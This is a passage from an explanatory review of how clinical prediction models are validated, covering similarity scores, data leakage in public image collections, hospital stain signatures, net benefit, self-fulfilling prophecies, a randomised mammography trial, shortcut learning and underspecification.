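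Cabitza and colleagues applied it to a model that diagnoses covid-19 from routine blood counts, trained on data from 1,736 patients at two hospitals in the Milan area. They first split these data in two in 102 different ways and compared the similarity of the two parts with the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in people with and without the disease). The correlation was 0.38, which they call moderate, but the practical effect was tiny. According to their regression line, moving from the lowest possible similarity to the highest would raise balanced accuracy by about three percentage points.

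They then tested the model on eight outside datasets from Italy, Spain, Brazil and Ethiopia.

| Dataset | Patients | Similarity score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy 3 | 224 | 0.447 | 0.89 |
| Italy 2 | 249 | 0.445 | 0.98 |
| Brazil 2 | 2,335 | 0.444 | 0.83 |
| Italy 1 | 337 | 0.439 | 0.97 |
| Brazil 3 | 345 | 0.348 | 0.80 |
| Brazil 1 | 1,301 | 0.341 | 0.75 |
| Ethiopia | 400 | 0.323 | 0.87 |
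| Spain | 120 | 0.315 | 0.66 |

AUROC averaged 0.84 and had a correlation of 0.74 with similarity. This correlation is much stronger than in the random splits and fits the idea that a model looks better when test patients resemble the training patients. With eight datasets, though, one or two unusual results can change it a great deal.

The similarity score also leaves out a lot, as the individual rows show. Italy 2 and Brazil 2 have practically the same similarity, but the model detected 84% of covid-19 cases in the first and 31% in the second. All three Brazilian datasets lacked one of the model's most important inputs, whether the patient had suspicious symptoms. Italy 3 was collected five months after the training data at one of the same two hospitals, and the model did worse on it than on data from two hospitals that weren't used in training.

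By Cabitza and colleagues' criteria, the model is externally valid if it performs acceptably on at least one dataset that differs enough from the training data. This is too lenient. The Ethiopian and Spanish datasets differ from the training data by about the same amount, yet a team with only the Ethiopian data would have reported a success, and a team with only the Spanish data would have reported a failure. Even the Ethiopian result is hard to interpret, because age was missing for every Ethiopian patient without covid-19 and the software filled it in.

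### Measuring similarity patient by patient

Most hospitals have some patients who resemble the development patients and some who do not, and a single score for a whole dataset hides this variation. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each patient separately. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. The network is trained only on development patients, so it makes larger errors on records that are unlike theirs. The size of the error measures how much a patient differs from the development patients.

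Developers can train an autoencoder once and send it to other hospitals without sharing any patients' data, whereas a membership model needs the records of both groups for every new comparison. An autoencoder also deals better with patients who are unlike anyone in either group. A membership model that uses logistic regression separates the groups with a straight boundary, and in a simulation it sometimes gave high similarity scores to points that were far from all the development data but on the same side of the boundary.

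Azizmalayeri and colleagues use the scores to answer three questions:

- **Does the model perform as well as in internal validation if the outside patients are weighted to resemble the development patients?** Patients who are common in the development data but rare in the outside data count for more. Debray helped develop a similar weighting for the AUROC.
- **How quickly does performance worsen as patients become less similar?**
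- **At the outside hospital, how well does the model perform for similar and dissimilar patients separately?**

The first two questions are for the hospitals that supplied the development data and want to know whether they can rely on the model. The third is for a new hospital that is thinking of adopting it.

They tried the method on a Dutch registry of patients who had a new aortic valve inserted through a blood vessel or a small incision. The five largest hospitals had 10,693 such patients, of whom 3.3% died within 30 days. The researchers built models to predict these deaths, leaving out one hospital at a time for testing. They measured performance by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for death and 0 for survival. Lower scores are better.

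Internal and external results differed at four of the five hospitals. When the researchers weighted patients to match the development data, the difference shrank or disappeared at three of those four. At hospital 4, for example, an ordinary external validation would have counted against the model, but closer analysis showed that errors rose gradually as patients became less similar to those in the development data, then sharply in the least similar tenth. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the other four hospitals could still use the model if software flagged very unusual patients and withheld predictions for them.

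For the third question, they called a patient dissimilar if the patient's error was above the 90th percentile of errors in the development data. The model did much worse for dissimilar patients at all five hospitals. At three of them, these patients made up a substantial share of all patients, so the researchers recommend adapting the model before using it there.

Part of this difference may come from the patients rather than the model. The Brier score gets worse when outcomes are harder to predict, even if every predicted risk is correct. For patients who all have a correctly predicted 2% risk of death, the expected score is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, while for a 10% risk it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If unusual patients are also sicker, they will have worse scores for this reason alone. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that AUROCs also differed between the two groups, which makes it less likely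 that higher risk explains the whole difference, but the AUROC also depends on case mix.

The gap at hospital 5 remained after weighting. About 2.7% of patients died there, compared with 3.4% at the other four hospitals. Weighting its patients to match the others in age, kidney function and other predictors raised the figure only to 2.8%. Patients with the same recorded characteristics seem to have had a lower chance of dying at hospital 5 than elsewhere. Weighting cannot correct for this because it uses only the predictors, not the outcome.

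### Test images that the model has already seen

Measuring the similarity between training and test patients assumes that they are different people, but researchers who use public image collections often cannot be sure of this. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed 61 papers on models that diagnose covid-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. More than half used public data. Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections, and the same images probably appear in several of them.

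Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for datasets assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. The makers of one such dataset merged several collections without realising that one of them already contained another. A team can therefore train a model on one dataset, test it on another with a different name, and unknowingly test it on its own training images. Neural networks can memorise images, so a high score on such a test is little evidence of how well the model will perform on new patients.

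Thirteen of the 61 papers reported an external validation, but in one of them the "external" data included both datasets used to train the model.

Training and test data can also overlap when both come from a single collection. A patient may have several X-rays, and a CT scan consists of many similar slices. If researchers divide the images at random, images of the same patient can end up in both sets. Roberts and colleagues ask authors to explain how they kept all of a patient's images in the same set.

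Even with no duplicates, two datasets can share a flaw because they come from the same source. Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison images from the same collection of X-rays. The patients in that collection were children aged one to five, while the covid-19 patients were adults. A model can do well on such data by telling children from adults, and it would also do well on a second test that drew on the same collection.

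### Hospital signatures in tissue images

The Cancer Genome Atlas is a public archive with more than 20,000 digital images of tumour tissue from many hospitals. Researchers have used it to train models that predict mutations, survival and other features from the tissue's appearance. The images are varied, but if researchers divide them at random, nearly every hospital contributes to both the training and the test images.

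Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained a neural network to recognise which hospital a tissue image came from, for six types of cancer. Its average AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Hospitals preserve and stain tissue differently and use different scanners, which leaves traces in the images. Standard methods for evening out the colours helped only a little, and the AUROC stayed above 0.85 with all of them.

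A model can exploit these traces if the hospitals' patients also differ. For example, if most patients at one hospital have a certain mutation, a model can predict the mutation by recognising that hospital's stain. To find out how often this happens, Howard and colleagues trained models to predict 58 features in two ways. They first used ordinary cross-validation, dividing the images into three groups without regard to hospital. They then kept all of each hospital's images in the same group, so that no model was tested on a hospital from its training data. For this second method, they used an optimisation method to assign hospitals to groups so that each feature was about equally common in all three.

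Keeping hospitals separate lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. The models could no longer predict 20 of the 56 features they had predicted with the ordinary division. The clearest case was genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients, where the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.507, no better than chance. Predictions of features that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as tumour grade, hardly changed.

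Some of the losses may have other causes. Certain mutations were rare, so chance could have affected the results, and for bowel cancer the researchers could not always balance the three groups well. But chance is a poor explanation for why ancestry became undetectable in both breast cancer and one type of lung cancer while visible features stayed detectable. Howard and colleagues recommend never testing a model on patients from hospitals that supplied its training data. They add that a model can carry biases from the training hospitals' stains even after it passes external validation.

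### What similarity scores leave out

Howard and colleagues also tried to identify the hospitals from clinical facts about the patients, such as age, ancestry and stage of cancer, but the average AUROC was only 0.623. A researcher using a membership model based on such facts might have concluded that the hospitals were fairly similar, although a network could tell their images apart almost without error. A similarity score covers only the characteristics used to calculate it, and Cabitza and colleagues call their own score "inscrutable" about which of those characteristics matter.

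Including more characteristics would not solve the whole problem. Hospital 5 in the valve study still differed after the researchers matched its patients on every predictor, because the relation between the predictors and death was different there. Conversely, two hospitals may have very different patients but share a misleading cue that accompanies the disease.

It is risky to infer how a model works from good results on dissimilar patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that stable performance may mean the model has learned a more fundamental relationship between predictors and outcome, though they advise checking this in several different groups. But a model that detects collapsed lungs using chest drains would also perform well at a second hospital with much older and sicker patients, as long as doctors there inserted the drain before taking the X-ray. If a membership model, which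 predicts which hospital a patient came from, had an AUROC of 0.90, this would seem a demanding test. Adding drains as a variable in the membership model would show only whether they were equally common at the two hospitals, not whether the diagnostic model relies on them.

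## Does accurate prediction mean that patients benefit?

An accurate prediction helps a patient only if someone sees it in time, it changes what they do, and the change makes the patient better off. External validation tests none of these steps, and it often uses old records of patients whose doctors never saw the predictions.

### From prediction to outcome

Suppose that 100 patients in a hospital are about to deteriorate, and a model flags 80 of them. Staff see 60 of the alerts in time. They change treatment because of the alert for 30 of those patients, and this prevents deterioration in one case out of five, so the model helps six patients. If the model flagged 90 of the 100 and the other rates stayed the same, it would help about seven. If it still flagged 80 but staff changed treatment after all 60 of the alerts they saw in time, with the same success rate, it would help 12.

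Alerts can come too late. A model that detects collapsed lungs from the chest drain is an extreme case, because doctors have already treated the patient. Other alarms may also respond to what clinicians have already done.

An alert can also arrive in time and change nothing, because doctors distrust it, had already chosen the same treatment, or don't know how to act on the predicted risk. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, point out that a predicted 40% risk of prostate cancer doesn't help doctors decide on a biopsy if nobody knows whether 40% is high or low.

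Even when the decision changes, the new treatment may not work. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) gives the example of an algorithm that identifies patients with severe heart failure. Doctors learn which patients need a decision about treatment, but not whether a heart transplant is the best option. A model can predict a patient's risk of dying very well without containing any information about how much a treatment would lower that risk.

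### Net benefit

Net benefit is a way to score the decisions that would follow from a model's predictions. It requires a threshold *t*, the lowest risk at which doctors would treat. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives the formula for *n* patients:

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and that, at a threshold of 10%, the model flags 80 of them and 200 of the healthy patients. At this threshold, each false positive counts one ninth (0.1/0.9) as much as a true positive.

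| Strategy | Ill patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.1 − 0.9 × 1/9 = 0 |
| Treat those the model flags | 80 | 200 | 0.08 − 0.2 × 1/9 ≈ 0.058 |

A net benefit of 0.058 is equivalent to finding 58 ill patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0 here because the share of patients who are ill happens to equal the threshold.

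The threshold reflects a judgement about harms. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it from the gain *G* from treating someone who is ill and the loss *L* from treating someone who is not. Treating a patient with risk *p* is worthwhile if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, so the threshold is *L*/(*L* + *G*). A threshold of 10% means that the gain is nine times the loss. A doctor who used this threshold for prostate cancer would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous tumour.

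People disagree about such trade-offs. A man with young children may accept a biopsy at a lower risk of cancer than an older man who dislikes invasive procedures. Researchers therefore usually plot net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, as a decision curve. Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it beats the alternatives across that whole range. They warn against first finding the thresholds at which a model does well and then telling patients to adopt them.

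Hoessly shows that a model beats treating no one exactly when the share of flagged patients who have the outcome is above the threshold, and beats treating everyone when the share among unflagged patients is below it. In the example, these shares are 29% (80/280) and 3% (20/720), so the model beats both alternatives at a 10% threshold.

The model that doubled the risks of ten patients has a lower net benefit than treating no one, even though its AUROC is a perfect 1. At a threshold of 30% it flags seven people, of whom two, or just under 29%, are ill. Its net benefit is 0.2 − 0.5 × 3/7, or about −0.014. A model that underestimates risks can instead do worse than treating everyone. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that had a lower net benefit than doing a biopsy on every man with a raised blood marker, because its risks were too low.

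Net benefit is a better guide to usefulness than the AUROC, but it accounts for the effect of treatment only through the risk threshold above which patients are treated. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. For every 100 patients with a 10% risk, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one side effect, so 10% is the lowest threshold that makes sense. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the lowest sensible threshold would be 5%.

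Suppose doctors choose 5% because they believe the more optimistic figure, but the drug only cuts the risk by a tenth. It will then do more harm than good to everyone with a risk between 5% and 10%. The net benefit in a validation study would be the same whichever figure was right, because it is calculated from who would get the drug and who had the outcome, without measuring the drug's effect. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold is not tied to the real harms and benefits of a specific action. A single threshold also ignores that patients differ in how much they gain from treatment and suffer from side effects, as *The continuous net benefit* (2024) discusses.

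### Risks that depend on past treatment

The predicted risk also depends on treatment. If developers ignore the treatments that patients received, the model predicts what will happen if doctors keep treating patients as before. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of death from pneumonia whose developers hoped that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The model predicted a low risk for patients with asthma, who had done well in the past because they often received intensive hospital care. Sending them home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

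The same problem affects QRISK3, which British family doctors use to decide who should take statins to prevent cardiovascular disease. Some people in its development data started statins during the follow-up period, and the developers ignored this. So a person's predicted risk may be low because similar people later took statins.

Adding treatment to the model as a predictor does not solve the problem. A New Zealand model built on data from over 400,000 people predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years for one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. If a doctor changes only the medication entry to "no", her predicted risk falls to 8%. This does not mean she should stop taking it, because patients on the medication had probably had high blood pressure earlier, which raised their risk and led to the prescription.

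All these models could pass an external validation at a hospital that treats patients the same way. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to predict a patient's risk under each treatment the doctor is considering. Such predictions require either data from randomised trials, which are often too small and too selective, or assumptions about why past patients received the treatments they did.

### How a harmful model can look accurate

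In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model can harm patients even if its accuracy doesn't fall once doctors start using it. They imagine a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital is withholding it from the people it would help.

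An invented example illustrates the effect on the AUROC. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, but it doubles the number of survivors among another 100 with fast-growing tumours.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
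| Deaths | 80 | 100 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Because the model only sorts patients into two groups, its AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that occurred among patients with fast-growing ones. This is (80/120 + 60/80)/2, or 0.71, before the change and (80/100 + 80/100)/2, or 0.80, afterwards. Twenty more people have died, but a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would think the model had improved.

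A helpful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. A model that separates the two groups has an AUROC of 0.70. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 20 heart attacks, but the AUROC falls to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. If the hospital withdrew the model because of this drop, patients would be worse off.

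Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, so we can't tell from the proofs how often this kind of harm occurs. The proofs do show that a high AUROC before deployment, including in an external validation, cannot rule out such harm.

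Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy example. The model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them survive. But calibration would also get worse in the heart attack example, where patients did better than predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the outcomes it predicts. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

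This conclusion is too strong. If the hospital had instead stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects. The argument also does not fit models that diagnose a condition the patient already has. Treating a blood clot does not change whether the clot was there when the model made its prediction.

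### What an impact study adds

An impact study measures what happens to patients when clinicians use a model. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2022) regard a cluster randomised trial as the ultimate test in *From algorithms to action*. In such a trial, researchers randomly choose which groups of clinicians get the model, then compare patient outcomes between the groups with and without it. Comparing a hospital's results before and after it adopts a model is easier but less reliable, because other things change over the same period.

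A cheaper option is to reuse an existing randomised trial of the treatment. Researchers calculate the average outcome of the patients whose random assignment matched what the model would have recommended. This estimates how good the recommendations are, but it can't show whether doctors would follow them.

The Swedish mammography trial, a large impact study of machine learning, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them spot possible cancers.

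Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.031). In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher, and they narrowly did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the 12% as a reduction that AI achieved, which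 the trial does not establish.

The published rates imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it, a difference of around 80. But only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm. Early detection may still have helped some of these women, but longer follow-up is needed to find out. In Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported mammography detected more cancers during screening*, Kristina Lång, one of the researchers, calls for studies of later screening rounds and of cost-effectiveness.

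The trial is still much better evidence of usefulness than an external validation of the software would be. It includes what radiologists did with the software's output, and because the women were randomly assigned to groups, the higher detection rate is very probably due to the AI-supported procedure. This conclusion doesn't require knowing which features of a scan the software responds to, just as a trial can show that a drug works before anyone understands how. For the same reason, the trial is no evidence that the software uses the right features. The results could have been identical if the software relied on some unexpected cue that accompanied tumours in these women's scans.

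The trial also tested the whole procedure at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from sorting the scans and how much from helping radiologists read them. Results might differ in a country with different scanners or only one radiologist per scan.

### How many models reach patients

Trials of this kind are rare. Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025), in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, took a random sample of 109 papers that introduced regression-based models between 1995 and 2020, and searched for later studies of those models. Other papers had externally validated the models from 18 of the 109 (17%). Only one of the 109 papers had a model with any impact assessments. There were two, and both had favourable results but weak designs.

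They also asked the developers whether clinicians used the models. Developers of 34 models replied, and half said that clinicians did. Of these 17 models, four had an external validation after publication and none had an impact study. Developers whose models are in use may have been more likely to reply, so half is probably too high for models in general. The search may also have missed some studies.

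It is unclear whether validation makes adoption more likely. Externally validated models had 2.7 times the odds of clinical use, but there were so few replies that the confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 22.

The sample contained no neural networks or other newer methods. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) say in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that very few of the thousands of published machine-learning models have reached routine use with a measurable effect on patients, though they give no count. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, a systematic review, found little robust evidence that AI systems directly reduce deaths, mainly because most studies used old records.

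Monitoring could catch some of the harm that nobody tested for in advance, but *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a monitoring plan. Van Amsterdam and colleagues add that American and European regulators' monitoring guidance focuses on predictive performance. In the radiotherapy example, a hospital following this guidance by tracking the AUROC would have seen it rise as more patients died.

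## Why can accuracy on new patients not identify a model's mechanism?

Researchers calculate AUROC, calibration and net benefit from a model's predictions for the test patients and those patients' outcomes. The calculation does not include how the model made its predictions. If two models give the same prediction for every test patient, they get the same scores, even if one responds to the lungs and the other to a label in the corner of the X-ray. Adding more patients of the same kind makes the scores more precise but does not help researchers tell the two models apart.

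Two models with different mechanisms may agree on the patients in a test and disagree on others. If they agreed on all patients, the choice between them would hardly matter to patients. Researchers can still learn about a model's mechanism from its predictions, but they have to find patients for whom the possible mechanisms would produce different predictions.

### The portable scanner

Suppose half of the patients given a chest X-ray at each of three hospitals have pneumonia. A shadow on the lung is visible in 85% of those with pneumonia and 15% of those without, so a model that predicts pneumonia from the shadow is right 85% of the time at all three. At hospitals A and B, staff X-ray very sick patients in bed with a portable scanner and send the others to the radiology department, so 90% of patients with pneumonia have a portable scan, compared with 10% of those without. The two kinds of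 scanner leave different traces in the image, so a model can be right 90% of the time at A and B by detecting which kind was used. Hospital C uses portable scanners for everyone.

| Correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients | Hospital A (training) | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that responds to the lung shadow | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| Model that responds to the scanner | 900 | 900 | 500 |

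Developers at hospital A who choose the most accurate model will choose the one that relies on the scanner. That model will again be 90% accurate in external validation at hospital B, and anyone who compares the two models there will wrongly prefer it. At hospital C, it diagnoses pneumonia in every patient and is correct for half of them.

A real neural network could use both cues. If the shadow and the type of scanner are independent both among patients with pneumonia and among those without it, the correct risks at hospital A are 98% for a patient with a shadow and a portable scan, 61% with the portable scan alone, 39% with the shadow alone and 2% with neither. A model that predicts these risks has an AUROC of 0.96 at A and B. At C, where every scan is portable, it still ranks patients by the shadow, and its AUROC is 0.85, which many researchers would call good. But it gives patients without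 a shadow a 61% risk of pneumonia when their true risk is 15%, so researchers who looked only at the AUROC could miss the problem even at C.

### How much a good result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the strength of a test result as evidence. Suppose a model is either sound, meaning that it reasons correctly, or relies on a shortcut. If it passes a test, then

odds that it is sound after the test = odds before × (chance that a sound model passes / chance that a shortcut model passes)

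Start from even odds, and suppose that a sound model has a 95% chance of passing at either B or C.

| Test | Chance that a shortcut model passes | Belief that the model is sound after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital B | 90% | 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51% |
| Hospital C | 5% | 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95% |

Passing at hospital B is good evidence that the model predicts well there, but almost no evidence about its mechanism. Passing at ten hospitals like B would raise the probability that the model is sound only to 63%, even if the ten results were independent. They would not be, because a cue that works at nine hospitals with the same scanning habits will very probably work at the tenth.

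These probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure them for a real network without some idea of which shortcuts it might be using. But the calculation does show that a test should include conditions under which a shortcut would fail. Patient-level similarity scores do not measure whether it does.

### Why training leads to shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In their training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network trained to tell them apart did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions of the shapes.

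The network could have classified the original pictures correctly using any of at least three cues: shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Position counts as a shortcut under Geirhos and colleagues' definition because it fails on systematically different data. An external validation can reveal a shortcut only if the new data differ in a way that affects the cue. Testing the network on pictures with the same arrangement but a blue background would not have revealed that it relied on position.

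A network can learn a shortcut only if the data contain one, and the usual training methods make it likely that it will. Training rewards any feature that separates the categories, whether or not it has much to do with what defines them. Once a network has found a simple predictor, the most common training objective does little to make it learn more, and the usual optimisation methods tend towards simple functions. A network may therefore learn a shortcut instead of the intended rule because the shortcut is easier to learn, even if it is no more accurate. Collecting more data does not help if the new data contain the same cue. The network's design also matters. A convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have learned the positions of the stars and moons.

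A model that performs as well as a human may not work in the same way, though people readily assume it does. Geirhos and colleagues compare this assumption to an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, despite their poor colour vision, but were smelling the paint. The researchers recommend not crediting a model with a sophisticated ability if a shortcut would explain its results, a rule adapted from animal psychology. This is a sensible default, but showing that a shortcut could explain a score doesn't show that the model uses it.

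Researchers can sometimes easily check whether a shortcut could explain a score. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a popular collection of children's chest X-rays, using only file properties such as dimensions, size and compression settings. It detected pneumonia with a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in cross-validation on the training set, but scored 0.496, about chance, on the official test set. A near-perfect score from randomly splitting that training set is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about lungs, although this result does not prove that networks trained on the X-rays use traces of the file format.

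### When several rules work equally well

In the scanner example, every attempt to train the most accurate model at hospital A would lead to the same flaw, because the scanner is the better predictor there. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different problem. If the scanner and the lung shadow were equally accurate at A, the data would favour neither, and which one the model relied on could depend on an accident of training, such as the network's random starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models may behave very differently on data from elsewhere.

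They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, each infected person infects β others a day and stays infectious for *D* days on average, so the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*. This rate is 0.3 a day if β is 0.5 and *D* is 5, and also if β is 0.4 and *D* is 10. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well, but 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and 40% in the second.

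D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in medical models that were advanced for their time. They trained ten versions of a network to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. The versions did about equally well on photographs from familiar types of camera, but their AUROCs varied significantly more on photographs from a type missing from the training data (p = 0.007). Two versions with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar types had clearly different calibration on the new one.

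Another experiment used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using three kinds of network with five random starts each, and all scored similarly on the ordinary test. They then altered details of the test records that partly reflect hospital routine, shifting the time of day of every entry and removing blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury.

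Performance fell, and the gaps between versions widened. Of two versions compared in detail, which differed only in their random start, one was far more sensitive to the changes, and their decisions mostly changed for different patients or at different times. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so good performance there did not require it. But the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effects of hospital routine from those of biology, because kidney function itself varies over the day, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge.

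The results for a model that classifies skin conditions were weaker. Ten versions of the model differed in accuracy on particular skin types, but only one of the four types tested showed more variation than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03).

Simple formulas can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores that predict eye pressure, each time choosing among variants that people nearly always inherit together. The scores were about equally accurate in British people, but their accuracy varied much more in people of other backgrounds. Accuracy in the first group was only weakly correlated with accuracy in the second (0.135).

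Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) followed this up on a larger scale in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. In their main experiments, they trained 1,000 networks on five kinds of medical image, in sets of 50. The networks within each set differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. All but two networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their set. Yet for some images, the diagnosis depended on which of the 50 networks the researchers used. The share of such images ranged from 1.2% for one set trained on blood cells to 50% for one trained on breast ultrasound.

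The 50% figure overstates typical disagreement because it counts an image even if only one network in 50 disagreed. Networks described as "statistically indistinguishable" can also differ in accuracy. In one set of ultrasound networks, accuracy differed by up to 16%, but the test was too small to rule out chance. Disagreement was also less common where networks were more accurate. It does not prove that two networks use different evidence, since they may respond to the same features and differ only on borderline cases. All 50 networks may also agree because they share a shortcut, and Lockfisch and colleagues found images that every network in a set got wrong.

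A validation study's result applies to the one trained network it tested. If the company retrains the network on the same data with a different random start, the new version may score the same at the original hospital but rely on different cues. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds that researchers need stronger evidence to claim that one model beats another when they account for variation from random starts.

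### Can success in many places reveal the mechanism?

Scientists often infer hidden mechanisms from outward behaviour by changing the conditions, as hospital C did. If a model keeps predicting well under enough different conditions, fewer shortcuts can explain its success. This is a good reply to the argument so far. In some settings, mathematicians have worked out how much variation is enough.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when something changes the causes, or any other variable except the outcome itself. Relations with other variables may change. Their method uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals or experiments:

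1. Take every possible set of predictors, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the same formula, with the same spread of errors, fits the outcome in every environment.
3. Keep the sets that pass, and report only the predictors that appear in all of them.

If the assumptions hold and the tests have a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% chance that every predictor the method reports is a true cause.

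Suppose breathing dust damages the lungs, and lung damage raises the level of a marker in the blood. Damage equals dust exposure plus random variation with a variance of 1, and the marker equals damage plus measurement error. At hospital 1, exposure and measurement error each have a variance of 1. At hospital 2, exposure has a variance of 4 and measurement error has a variance of 3. The table shows the best formula for predicting damage at each hospital and its average squared error.

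| Predictors | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Same at both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2.00 | error 5.00 | no |
| Dust | 1.00 × dust, error 1.00 | 1.00 × dust, error 1.00 | yes |
| Marker | 0.67 × marker, error 0.67 | 0.63 × marker, error 1.88 | no |
| Both | 0.50 × dust + 0.50 × marker, error 0.50 | 0.75 × dust + 0.25 × marker, error 0.75 | no |

Only dust passes, so the method correctly identifies it as the cause. But the formulas that use both dust and the marker are more accurate at both hospitals. A developer who wants the best predictions will include the marker, and would be right to if the laboratory's precision were stable.

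The method depends heavily on how the environments differ. With data from a single hospital, the empty set passes automatically, so the method identifies no causes, and data from very similar hospitals are little better. If the two hospitals in the example differed only in their laboratories, lung damage would have the same distribution at both, so the empty set would pass and the method would identify no causes. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normally distributed errors, the method finds all the causes if a separate intervention acts on each predictor. A single intervention can be enough if it acts on the right variable, which in the example is dust exposure, and researchers don't need to know which variable that is.

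Two of the assumptions fit clinical prediction badly. They require that differences between hospitals don't act directly on the outcome and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes. The first fails when hospitals differ in how common a disease is or how they define it. In the pneumonia example, where half the patients are ill, 85% of those with a lung shadow have pneumonia. If only 10% of patients were ill, the figure would be 39%, even if the shadow were just as visible. Because the figure changes, the method would reject the shadow, although it is sound evidence of pneumonia.

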